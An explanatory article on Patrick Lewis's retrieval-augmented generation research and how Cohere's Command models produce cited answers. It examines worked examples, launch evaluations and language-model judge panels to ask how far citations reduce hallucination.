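# Patrick Lewis and Cohere's grounded generation and citation features

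## Patrick Lewis's work on retrieval and his role at Cohere

Patrick Lewis is a machine-learning researcher and the first author of the 2020 paper that gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name. A RAG system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. In 2022 Lewis joined Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's models can write an answer from supplied documents and cite the documents that support particular passages, a feature the company calls grounded generation and presents as a remedy for hallucination.

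### Why language models hallucinate

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until those estimates fit a large body of text. The parameters also come to encode many facts, but only as a by-product of prediction. If a fact was rare in the training text or changed afterwards, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token and produces a sentence. That sentence will usually be well formed, but it may not be true.

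"Hallucination" can mean that a model's statement is false, or that the documents given to the model don't support it. A true statement that appears nowhere in those documents is a hallucination only in the second sense, while a model that faithfully copies a mistaken document hallucinates only in the first. In *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*, an explainer for the chipmaker NVIDIA built around an interview with Lewis, Merritt (2023) uses the word in the first sense, for a plausible but incorrect answer.

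The first sense is also the most important one in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and his colleagues wrote that models that store all their knowledge in their parameters are hard to update and inspect, and prone to hallucinate. In one of their examples, Facebook's BART model was given the prompt "define middle ear" and placed the middle ear between the middle ear and the nose.

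Retrieval gives a model a second store of knowledge, made of ordinary text, outside its parameters. The model can take the answer from text retrieved into its input, and people can read the store, correct it or replace it with a newer one. The answer may still be false, because the documents may contain errors, the search may return the wrong ones, or the model may write something they don't support.

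### The 2020 paper

To build the store, Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. One neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second network does the same to the question. The retriever scores each passage by the dot product of its vector and the question's (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), keeps the highest-scoring passages and converts their scores into probabilities. The generator, BART, then receives the question joined to a passage and writes an answer.

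The two parts meet in one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is one retrieved passage. *p(z|x)* is the probability the retriever assigns to that passage for that question, and *p(y|x,z)* is the probability that the generator produces the answer given both the question and the passage. The two sides are only approximately equal because the sum covers the top-scoring passages and leaves out the millions of others.

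For example, suppose the retriever returns two passages with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The generator gives answer A a probability of 0.6 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second, so A scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. It gives answer B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, so B scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. A scores higher, even though the second passage alone strongly favours B.

The same sum trains the retriever, so nobody has to label which passage holds the answer to a training question. Training raises the probability of the known right answer, which it can do by shifting weight towards passages that make the generator more likely to produce it. However, the retriever's initial version came from an earlier project that had used labelled passages, including some for Natural Questions, one of the paper's main tests. The formula describes RAG-Sequence, which assumes one passage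 for the whole answer. A variant called RAG-Token computes the sum separately for each token, so a single answer can draw on several passages.

Natural Questions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that exactly match a reference answer. RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 and RAG-Token 44.1. The best earlier system in the comparison, which copied its answers out of retrieved passages, scored 41.5. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 34.5, or 36.6 with extra training aimed at facts. RAG had 626 million trainable parameters, but it also used an index of about 15 billion stored numbers, so comparing parameter counts slightly favors RAG. These were the best results of 2020, but one of Lewis's later systems beat them by almost twenty points in August 2022.

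Lewis and colleagues also checked whether the facts in the system's answers came from the store. They listed 82 political posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and put the same questions to the system with a Wikipedia copy from each date. The system named the right leader about 70% of the time with the matching copy, but with the wrong copy it did so only 12% of the time in one direction and 4% in the other. This is fairly strong evidence that, for this sort of question, the text in the store mattered more than what the parameters held.

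A human comparison provides more direct evidence on hallucination. RAG and plain BART each wrote quiz clues in the style of the television show *Jeopardy!*, and evaluators compared 452 pairs for factuality, which the paper defines as whether trusted outside sources can corroborate a statement. They judged RAG more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART in 7.1%. The rest were ties or produced no majority. The share where both were factual is 17% in the paper's text but 11.7% in its table. The table's column adds up to 100, so the error is probably in the text. RAG clearly did better, but on a narrow task and against a small model. The comparison also tests only the first kind of hallucination, since the evaluators checked the clues against the world and not against the passages RAG had retrieved.

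The 2020 system returned plain text without citations. Lewis and colleagues named provenance as an open problem. A developer could look up which passages the retriever had fetched, but citing a source was difficult because the system generated each answer from a weighted blend of passages. As the system wrote a clue about Hemingway, the weight on one passage rose when it began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and the weight on another rose when it began *The Sun Also Rises*. The weights levelled out after the first token of each title, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that BART could finish the titles from its own parameters. On Natural Questions, RAG still got 11.8% right in cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A footnote to the top passage would have looked valid for those correct answers, even though the passage did not contain them.

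Several people share the credit for RAG. Lewis was then a doctoral student at University College London and worked at Facebook's London AI lab. He told Merritt that he had plugged another Meta team's retrieval system into the work in progress and that the first results were unexpectedly good. He also credited major contributions to Ethan Perez and Douwe Kiela. Kiela gives a largely compatible account in Madrona's *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*. He says that he and Perez had been looking for a way to ground language in Wikipedia's text, and then found that Lewis and his supervisor, Sebastian Riedel, already had very good models for open-domain question answering (answering factual questions on any subject).

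### From retrieval to citation at Meta

Two projects from Lewis's last year at Meta (formerly Facebook) were steps towards citation. The better known is Atlas. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), on which Lewis and Gautier Izacard share first authorship, tested whether a model with retrieval could learn a task from a handful of examples, as very large models do. The model processes each retrieved passage separately alongside the question, then attends to all of them together as it generates an answer. With 11 billion parameters and 64 training examples, it reached 42.4% on Natural Questions, almost three points above PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Trained on the full set of examples and retrieving from Wikipedia, it reached 64.0%.

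Atlas did not cite its sources either. But to train its retriever, the team had to measure how much each passage helped the model, and they tried four methods. One tracks how strongly the model attends to each passage while it writes. Another removes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the right answer becomes. Izacard and colleagues used these measurements only as training signals, but the measurements are also relevant to what researchers call citation faithfulness, which is whether the model actually drew a statement from the document it cites.

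The other project dealt with citation support, meaning whether a cited document backs the statement it is cited for. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit et al., 2022) describes SIDE, a system that looks for weak references on Wikipedia and proposes better ones. Lewis, listed with Meta AI, is the fourth of thirteen authors, and Fabio Petroni and Samuel Broscheit are joint lead authors.

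SIDE takes a Wikipedia sentence that has a citation, turns the sentence and its context into search queries, and runs them against a snapshot of 134 million web articles. A verification model then scores how well each candidate passage, and passages from the source Wikipedia already cites, support the claim. If a candidate outscores the existing source, SIDE suggests it as a replacement. The verification model was trained on Wikipedia to rank the references that editors had chosen above other search results.

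Petroni and colleagues showed crowd workers Wikipedia's existing source and SIDE's suggested replacement without telling them which was which. For the tenth of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their claims, the workers preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. SIDE also identified citations that Wikipedia's editors had already marked as failing. At a threshold strict enough to catch only 15% of these, about 90% of its flags were correct.

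Two details complicate these results. Many of the failed citations pointed to something like a newspaper's front page, so a crude rule based only on how specific the web address was did surprisingly well. The crowd workers also agreed with each other only weakly. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.2 on which source was better and 0.11 on whether Wikipedia's source contained enough evidence. People apparently also find it hard to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and any later percentage for "supported" citations is subject to the same difficulty.

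SIDE checks claims that people wrote, while Cohere's models write the claims and attach the citations themselves. The two share a problem, but this is not evidence that Cohere reused SIDE's methods. Lewis was interested in this problem before he joined Cohere. *Patrick Lewis*, a biography from his Meta years on the conference-talk site Underline, describes him as interested in models that "precisely access, apply and attribute knowledge".

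### Lewis at Cohere

Lewis joined Cohere in 2022, according to TIME's *Patrick Lewis* (2024), a short profile in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In February 2023, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)* (2023), a podcast interview, introduced him as a research scientist based in London. Weaviate Podcast's *Patrick Lewis on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced him in much the same way on 14 November 2023. Merritt, in a piece first published the next day, wrote that Lewis led a RAG team at the company. By September 2024, TIME listed him as director of machine learning. ESA's *Dr.Nils Reimers*, a European Space Agency speaker page, gives the same title to Reimers, a colleague who works on search.

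The latest dated statement of his title is from TIME. An online bibliography, *Patrick Lewis*, lists papers under a Cohere affiliation up to 2025, including one on using a panel of models to grade model output. His page on dblp, a computer-science index, is titled *Patrick S. H. Lewis* and lists him as a co-author of a 2025 conference paper. Neither page establishes what post he held in late 2026, or whether he was still at Cohere.

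The strongest claim for Lewis's part in Cohere's citation feature comes from a TIME journalist, who wrote in one sentence of a very short profile that since joining he has expanded RAG "by creating AI systems that cite any external sources used". TIME also discloses that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Cohere. Together with Merritt's remark about the RAG team, the profile is good evidence that Lewis worked on cited answers and led people who did. Neither source shows that he designed any particular Cohere model, or the format in which those models write citations. Cohere releases its models as the work of teams, and credit for them belongs with the company.

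Lewis told TIME he hopes that one day "the entire world could be with footnotes", there for anyone who wants to investigate. On this view, the purpose of a citation is to let people check the model's answers, which is a more modest aim than making those answers correct. According to TIME's profile, his interest in how computers might help people use knowledge began when he was a chemistry student and first toyed with language models.

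His longer interviews covered the engineering. The Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interviewed him a second time for *Patrick Lewis (Cohere)* (2024), filmed in Seattle in June 2024. The hosts made it under a partnership with Cohere and state that nobody told them what to say. The subjects included the balance between faithfulness and fluency (an answer that sticks closely to its documents may read less smoothly), the difference between searching a company's files and searching the web, and the design of interfaces for research tools. The published outline lists these subjects but doesn't give his positions on them. According to the podcast's description of the first interview, he was working on models that are easier to update and that do well on question answering and fact checking.

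### Cohere releases with cited answers

- **2023, Chat API.** This is the interface through which developers' software talks to Cohere's models. As Cohere's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a page of its documentation, describes it, a developer sends a question with a set of documents and gets back an answer with inline citations.
- **March 2024, Command R.** Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called it "targeted explicitly at RAG" in an interview that ran as Value the Markets' *Tired of AI doomsday tropes, Cohere CEO says his goal is technology*.
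- **April 2024, Command R+.** Gomez listed RAG with citations among the strengths of this larger model when he spoke to Radical Blog, which belongs to one of Cohere's investors.
- **March 2025, Command A.** Cohere's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, promised "verifiable citations".
- **May 2026, Command A+.** Cohere kept the feature in this model.

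## How Command R writes an answer with citations

Command R writes the search queries and the answer, and the developer's own software runs the searches in between. Cohere illustrates the process in its documentation with the question "Who is more popular: Nsync or Backstreet Boys?" The example code calls Command A+, the 2026 model, but the stages are the same for Command R.

### Finding the documents

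The model first receives the question and an instruction to write search queries. In Cohere's sample run it wrote two, "popularity of NSync" and "popularity of Backstreet Boys". A longer sample list has seven, including one for a comparison and one about album sales. The model can also write none if a search seems unlikely to help. Later stages can't make up for what the queries miss. For example, two separate searches on popularity may well return a page about each band but no page that compares them.

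The developer's software runs the queries against a web search engine or a company's files and splits the results into chunks. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, recommends chunks of about 100 to 400 words in its model card for Command R (the technical description published with the model's files). Each chunk consists of short labelled fields, such as a title and a text. Short chunks make citations easier to check because Command R cites whole chunks, not sentences within them. But a chunk can lose context from the full page.

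If there are more chunks than the model's input can hold, Cohere suggests sorting them with Rerank, a separate model, and dropping the lowest-ranked. Maginative's *Cohere Announces Rerank 3.5* explains that Rerank processes the query and a candidate document together. The retriever in Lewis's 2020 paper encoded them separately, which is fast because the passage vectors can be computed in advance. Rerank has to run again for every candidate, so it suits a shortlist better than a full document collection.

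Cohere announced Rerank 5 in its release notes, *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*. The model's scores are meant to be comparable across queries, so a developer can set one cut-off for which chunks reach the language model. A cut-off that is too strict removes the chunk that contains the answer. Rerank scores relevance, not truth, so it can rank a false page on the right subject first.

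### Accurate grounded generation

The remaining chunks go into the model's prompt, numbered from 0, followed by an instruction with four parts. Cohere Labs calls the default procedure accurate grounded generation. The example on the card asks for the biggest penguin in the world. Document 0 states that emperor penguins are the tallest and grow up to 122 cm, and document 1 that they live only in Antarctica. The model then works through four steps:

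1. It lists the documents that are relevant to the question. Here it lists both.
2. It lists the documents containing facts that a good answer should cite. Again it lists both.
3. It writes the answer in plain prose, without citations.
4. It writes the answer again and puts tags around the passages that come from a document. Each tagged passage is a grounding span, and its tags carry the document's number.

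The model produces all four steps by ordinary next-token prediction. The lists stay in its context while it writes, so they can steer the answer, but the procedure has no separate program to check them. If the model leaves a needed document off the first list, it will probably write an answer that ignores that document. The instruction also doesn't guarantee that step 4 repeats the words of step 3, although it does in the example.

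The finished answer begins, "The Emperor Penguin is the tallest or biggest penguin in the world." Document 0 supports "tallest", but neither document supports "biggest", so that claim is a hallucination even though it is true of living penguins. The tagging worked well here because the model left "or biggest" outside the tags, so a careful reader can see that no source supports it. However, untagged text can also be a harmless connecting phrase or a supported fact that the model failed to tag, and the format doesn't distinguish between these cases.

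The instruction allows the model to write "None" when no document is relevant, but it still calls for an answer and doesn't mention declining. In *Command models get an August refresh* (2024), Cohere announced new versions of Command R and Command R+ that "will decline unanswerable questions". That change has to come from the models' training or from a different instruction.

### The penguin example

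Cohere's Chat API returns the answer as clean text, with a separate list of citations. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, each citation gives the start and end of a span in the answer, the text of that span, and its source or sources.

The documentation's simplest example asks, "Where do the tallest penguins live?" It supplies three documents:

- Document 0: "Emperor penguins are the tallest."
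- Document 1: "Emperor penguins only live in Antarctica."
- Document 2: "Animals are different from plants."

The answer is "Emperor penguins are the tallest penguins. They only live in Antarctica." It comes with three citations:

| Characters | Text of the span | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Emperor penguins | Document 0 |
| 25–42 | tallest penguins. | Document 0 |
| 61–72 | Antarctica. | Document 1 |

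Counting starts at 0, and the end number is the position just after the span's last character, so 0–16 covers sixteen characters. Document 2 is irrelevant, and the model doesn't cite it.

Neither cited document answers the question alone, so the model had to combine them. No citation covers the word "They", which joins the two facts. The words "only live in" are also outside the cited spans, although document 1 supports them. A span is therefore best read as a pointer to the claim around it, but a citation attached to one word can make a whole sentence look supported.

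The boy-band example goes wrong here. Its sample answer states that the Backstreet Boys "achieved a greater level of success than NSYNC" and cites the third of four chunks. That chunk compares the Backstreet Boys with the Jonas Brothers and One Direction, and doesn't mention NSYNC. None of the other chunks ranks the Backstreet Boys against NSYNC. The claim may be true, but the citation doesn't support it, and this comparison is what the user asked about. Cohere presents the example as a success. The search probably contributed to the error, since all four chunks come from separate articles about the two bands.

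### Fast citations

In fast mode the model skips the plain answer and writes the tagged one directly. This nearly halves the text it generates for a long answer, because accurate mode writes the answer twice. When the answer appears on screen word by word, fast mode shows citations along with the words, while accurate mode shows them after the whole answer is finished.

Cohere Labs writes that fast mode "sacrifices some grounding accuracy", and Cohere's documentation describes its citations as slightly less precise, but neither gives a figure. A likely reason is that in accurate mode the model places the tags after it has written the complete answer, whereas in fast mode it has to open a tag before it has written the words inside.

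Cohere describes fast citations as appearing at the moment the model uses a source. The output shows only when the model wrote the citation, which doesn't establish that the model relied on the cited source for its answer.

Cohere's examples don't help much in comparing the modes. The code under the "accurate" heading in *RAG Citations* selects fast mode. In a weather example in *Citations for tool use (function calling)*, both modes attach the same two sources to the same two temperatures, but that task is very easy.

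Not every model offers both citation modes. Microsoft's *Cohere Command R 08-2024* describes both for the August 2024 version of Command R. But Oracle's *Class CitationOptionsV2*, a reference page for developers on Oracle's cloud, states that Command R7B (December 2024) and Command A (March 2025) support only fast citations or none.

### Training and the prompt template

Cohere trained Command R to cite using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between answers and the preferred ones become more likely. Both used a specific prompt template, a fixed arrangement of rules, conversation, numbered documents and final instruction. Cohere Labs warns that departing from this template may reduce performance. The model learned to cite in response to that arrangement, so it may cite less reliably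 with another.

Cohere's *Prompting Command R and R+* shows how to change the template by replacing its four-part instruction with a request for a single answer that has document numbers in square brackets. The result is easier to read but contains less information, because a bracketed number marks only the end of a span, whereas a tag marks both its beginning and end. The reader has to guess how far back each number applies.

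The requested style also affects the answer and its citations. When Cohere asks for the penguin answer in the style of David Attenborough, the model writes that the emperor penguin is the largest of its kind and describes it emerging from icy waters. It attaches citations only to the height and the word "Antarctic".

Lewis probably wrote this guidance, or at least submitted it. Hugging Face's *Update Readme with tool-use/RAG prompting guide* (2024) records its addition to the Command R model card in March 2024. Before merging the change, a member of Cohere's research organisation wrote "This is great" to the account patrick-s-h-lewis, apparently as the change's author. This evidence about Lewis's own work is more specific than the press profiles, but it doesn't show that he designed the citation format.

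### Tool use

Command R can call other tools besides search. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the developer's software runs the tool. The results take the place of the documents in the prompt, and the model writes a cited answer from them.

The list can include a tool called "directly_answer". Cohere trained the model to choose it when no other tool is needed, for instance to return a greeting or ask a clarifying question. If the model chooses it for a factual question, the answer comes from the model's parameters and there is no document to cite. Cohere's API reference page, *Chat*, describes a later setting that lets developers require or forbid tool use in Command R7B and newer models.

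An answer can be incomplete even when it draws on real search results that support every cited phrase. In one of Cohere's examples, the model searches for the biggest penguin and receives a Guinness World Records page and a Wikipedia article. It answers, with citations throughout, that the emperor penguin is the largest living species and that the extinct colossus penguin was much larger. According to the Guinness text, however, the colossus penguin was the largest known species only until the discovery of another, *K. fordycei*. The answer omits this, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the colossus penguin holds the record.

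Command R+ can use tools over several steps, using the result of one call to inform the next. Cohere Labs lists the same ability for Command R. Cohere's *Multi-step Tool Use (Agents)* gives the example "Who is the mayor of the capital of Ontario?" The model has to find that the capital is Toronto before it can search for Toronto's mayor. In single-step use, it can call several tools at once but can't use one result to write the next query. Cohere Labs describes the multi-step process as a cycle of action, observation and reflection, which the model repeats until it writes a final response.

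In a longer example in Cohere's prompting guide, the user provides a dataset and asks for the age and citizenship of the artists behind the three most streamed songs on Spotify in 2023. The model writes a plan, runs code to inspect the data, runs more code to pick the songs, and sends seven web searches, one of them a duplicate. Its answer cites the code's output for the artists' names and the search results for most of the personal details. It writes that it couldn't find the information for Eslabon Armado and Peso Pluma.

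The example also contains an error in its code. The user asked which songs were streamed most in 2023, but the code keeps only songs released that year before sorting them by streams, so it could leave out an older song that belongs on the list. The citation correctly identifies the code's output as the source of the names, so a reader would have to inspect the code to notice the mistake. The ages given for Miley Cyrus and Bizarrap, which the user asked for, have no citation. The model worked them out from cited birth dates, and they will go out of date.

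A correct citation to a tool shows only that the answer matches what the tool returned. In the weather example, the model answers that it is currently 24°C in Madrid and 28°C in Brasilia, and cites the result of each call. The tool is a few lines of demonstration code with those temperatures typed in, so it would return them whatever the actual weather.

Another limit appears when a search finds nothing. In a different Cohere tutorial, the model searches for code examples, finds none, and reports this without a citation. The user can't tell from the answer whether no examples exist or the query was poor.

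### What changed in Command A and Command A+

By 2025 Cohere was treating RAG as one form of tool use. Cohere's *Using Command A on Hugging Face* shows that the prompt template presents supplied documents as the results of a tool named "direct-injected-document". The template, rather than the model, inserts the call to this tool, followed by the documents, so supplied files and search results reach the model in the same form.

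The training examples followed the same pattern, according to *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model: a user's request and a list of tools, then reasoning about which tools to use, then the tool calls and their outputs, and finally an answer with citations to those outputs. Cohere's trained annotators produced some of the examples, and other annotators reviewed them several times. Cohere also used models to generate whole sequences of reasoning and tool calls, and language models to judge their quality. The report doesn't mention a separate check that each cited output supports the span of text it is cited for.

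After supervised fine-tuning came preference training, with judgments decided by a majority of at least three annotators. It used a method called Contrastive Policy Gradient. For two answers to the same prompt, training reduces this quantity:

$$\left(\big[R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big]-\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right]\right)^2$$

Here *R* is the reward an answer receives, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives it, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under a reference model. The number *β* controls how far the model in training may move from the reference. Suppose the better answer has a reward of 1, the worse one has 0, and *β* is 0.5. The quantity reaches zero when the difference between the two logarithms is 2. The ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's is then about 7.4 times what it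 was under the reference model. Since the reward applies to the whole answer, a well-written answer with one bad citation could still receive the higher reward.

Cohere became less strict about the template for documents. It tells developers that, with Command A, putting documents in an ordinary message may work as well as or better than grounded generation. It still advises following the template for tool use.

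Two of Cohere's own Command A examples show that the model could still make unsupported or doubtful statements. In one, the user asks what Man has always dreamed of, and a supplied essay claims that the answer is destroying the moon. The model gives this as one of two answers without indicating that it is only the essay's opinion. In the other, a sales database returns a total of 10000 with no currency, and the model reports £10000. The added pound sign is a small hallucination, but it could matter a lot in a real sales report.

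Command A+ has a more detailed citation format than Command R. According to Cohere Labs' model card, a plain tag opens each cited span, and the closing tag lists the sources by tool call number and the result numbers within each call. A single span can therefore cite results 1 and 2 of one search and result 0 of another. Command A+ names its sources after writing the span, whereas Command R puts the document number in the opening tag, before the span.

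In the open-weight version, which anyone can download and run, a developer has to turn these citations on with a setting. The card repeats the sales example with citations on. This time the model writes the total as 10000, without a currency, and cites the database result for both that figure and the 250 units sold.

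## How Cohere presented citations as a remedy for hallucination

In March 2024, Cohere promised businesses "clear citations that mitigate the risk of hallucinations" in its launch post, *Command-R* (2024), and called these citations unique to the model. Two weeks later, in the newsletter *Advancing RAG with Command R to Solve Real Business Problems* (2024), the company wrote that businesses "can't afford the risk of model hallucinations" and again offered source citations as a way to mitigate that risk.

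Cohere made a stronger promise for the larger Command R+ in a post dated 4 April 2024 on its site. In *Cohere Introduces Command R+*, Gomez (2024), Cohere's chief executive, advertised RAG "with citation to reduce hallucinations" and wrote that the model improves accuracy and provides citations that "mitigate hallucinations". An online record of the March post also lists him as its author. Neither post mentions Lewis.

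Gomez named finance, HR, sales, marketing and customer support as uses for Command R+. The March post included a customer-support project at a Fortune 500 company. Borderless AI, a customer quoted in Cohere's *Introducing Command R+ A Scalable LLM Built for Business*, planned to answer questions about employment law, payroll rules and tax. A wrong answer about payroll could be expensive, so it matters whether citations prevent errors or only make them easier to find.

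### What a citation can do

"Mitigate" could mean that there are fewer hallucinations or that each one does less harm. A business could read three separate claims into Cohere's wording:

- The model makes fewer false statements.
- Readers can catch the false statements that remain.
- The model declines to answer when the documents lack the answer.

Citations most directly help readers catch errors. A reader can open the cited chunk and check whether it supports the marked words. This works well for statements that the document doesn't support. It works less well when the document itself is wrong, though the reader may notice that the source looks old or unreliable.

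Citations also help only if someone checks them. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers contain an error that checking the source would reveal, and staff check one answer in five at random. They will catch about two of the ten errors.

It is less clear whether citing also leads the model to make fewer false statements. Most of the benefit probably comes from the documents, which the model would have with or without citations. Citing could also help, depending on when it happens. In accurate mode, the model first lists the documents worth citing, which may keep the answer close to them, but it adds the citation tags after writing the answer. In fast mode, a document's number comes just before the words it applies to, so it could influence them. Training on cited answers might also teach a model to prefer statements it can cite.

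A fair test would run the same model on the same documents with citations on and off, and count the false statements in each case. Cohere's launch comparisons didn't do this.

Citations can't make a model decline to answer when no document contains the answer. The model can still write an answer and leave it untagged. A developer could block answers that have no citations, but that would also block supported answers that the model failed to tag. It would still let through errors like the boy-band comparison, which had a citation that didn't support it. Cohere's product history suggests that declining to answer and citing sources are separate abilities. On its Command R model page, Cohere lists the August 2024 change that made the models decline in the same line as a change that lets them do RAG without citations.

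### The caveat in the documentation

Cohere begins the RAG guide in its documentation with a promise much like the one in its launch posts, that grounding answers in documents works by "minimizing hallucinations". At the end, however, it warns developers that "RAG does not guarantee accuracy". If the documents are out of date, inaccurate or biased, the answer may be too. The model may also hallucinate even with good documents, although Cohere says RAG greatly reduces the risk.

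Cohere says this is why it emphasizes inline citations, "which allow users to verify the information". In this account, retrieval reduces the number of errors and citations help people find the rest. It is more careful than the account in the launch posts, and it fits Lewis's hope for a world with footnotes.

### The 2024 launch comparisons

For Command R, Cohere asked people to compare its answers with those of Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on a range of business RAG tasks, judging fluency, usefulness and citations together. A separate test used three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. All the models searched Wikipedia, and an answer counted as correct if it contained certain key phrases. Cohere reported that Command R beat comparable models in tests with an outside search model, and that its lead grew with Cohere's own search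 tools. Because the lead grew when the search tools changed, the increase is evidence about search rather than citations.

The human comparison for Command R+ was closer to a test of citations. Cohere used 250 varied documents with requests for summaries, and people judged fluency, citation quality and overall usefulness. They assessed citations sentence by sentence, and each citation was linked to a chunk of a source document. Claude 3 Sonnet received worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4 wrote a summary first and inserted citations afterwards, much as Command R does in accurate mode. Command R+ used Cohere's own RAG interface. Since Cohere got cited summaries from both rivals by prompting them, the built-in training and format probably set its own models apart.

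Sebastian Ruder, then a researcher at Cohere, wrote in *Command R+* (NLP News, 2024) that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on an internal human evaluation of "citation fidelity". But the chart he included shows overall preference, which combines citation quality with fluency and usefulness, so a well-written summary with mediocre citations could win. Cohere chose the test set and kept it private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Ruder wrote that it is challenging to evaluate the trustworthiness of cited answers.

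Cohere also tested models on multi-hop questions, which take several searches in sequence, like the one about the mayor of Ontario's capital. Every model had the same search tools, which searched Wikipedia for HotpotQA and the internet for Bamboogle and StrategyQA. According to NLP News, Command R+ outperformed similarly priced models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large.

In March, Cohere scored multi-hop answers by looking for key phrases. By April, it was scoring HotpotQA and Bamboogle answers by a majority vote of three language models, and it checked the results against human judgments on a thousand examples.

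### How a panel of language models grades answers

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes this method. Lewis is the last of its nine authors, all at Cohere. The method is meant to address two problems. Exact text matching is too strict, and it penalized Cohere's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style when the reference answer used the American one. Using a single large model as the judge is expensive, and such judges tend to favor their own answers.

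The panel consists of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three fairly small models from different companies. Each one receives the question, the answer, a reference answer and some graded examples. It outputs "True" if the answer is correct and "False" if it isn't, and the majority decides. For open-ended chat, the judges give scores from 1 to 5, and the method averages them.

To see how well this worked, Verga and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of Cohere's human annotators. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

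$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases in which the two agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. These were the results on questions that needed only one search:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
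|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost, but part of GPT-4's weakness came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink and to ignore outside facts, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered the panel's kappa to 0.699. Haiku alone slightly outperformed the panel on HotpotQA in the table, and on Bamboogle by 0.898 to 0.896.

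Command R helped grade Command R+, which could have biased the scores. Verga and colleagues found that on Bamboogle, each model's score was most inflated when the model judged itself. A majority vote limits this problem because Command R can't pass a wrong answer unless another judge agrees.

Later work gives more reason for caution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. The models often made the same mistakes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with this formula:

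$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

With *k* = 9 judges and an average correlation *φ̄* of 0.391, the panel provides the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would provide about 1.7. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and clearly beat it on two others. Cohere's judges compared an answer with a reference, which is a different and probably easier task, so the human agreement figures are better evidence about Cohere's scores than these results.

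In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that a single faulty judge can bias the standard method without limit. This is mainly a problem when the method averages scores. In a true-or-false vote among three judges, a faulty judge changes the result only when the other two disagree.

For the claims about hallucination, the main limitation is that the judges can mark an answer correct when it gives a wrong figure alongside the right one. In one graded example, the question is how large the most populous city in Punjab is. The answer gives 3,767 square kilometres according to one source and 310 according to another. The reference answer is 310, and the judges are instructed to mark the answer correct, even though the other figure is about twelve times too large.

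The judges also don't see the retrieved documents. An answer with a useless citation, or with none, can get full marks if it contains the reference answer. The scores measure whether answers are correct but don't measure citation quality.

### The evidence for Command A

Cohere used the same kind of panel in its 2025 technical report. In *Command A*, it compared the model with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on five standard RAG tests:

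| Test | Command A | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRAGBench | 72.9 | 66.6 | 40.3 |
| StrategyQA | 76.7 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| Bamboogle | 76.0 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| DROP | 91.1 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| HotpotQA | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

ChatRAGBench averages scores across ten datasets of multi-turn conversations. DROP and this version of HotpotQA supply the documents, while StrategyQA and Bamboogle require the model to search for them. Command A clearly beat GPT-4o on ChatRAGBench, narrowly beat it on DROP, tied with it on two tests and lost to it on StrategyQA. DeepSeek V3 was within six points of Command A everywhere except ChatRAGBench, so its very low score there may be related to the conversational format.

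These are good results for a model of its time, and they support the claim that Command A could answer questions accurately from documents. They don't show that citations contributed to the accuracy. In the same report, Cohere wrote that RAG "mitigates hallucinations", which credits retrieval rather than the citations.

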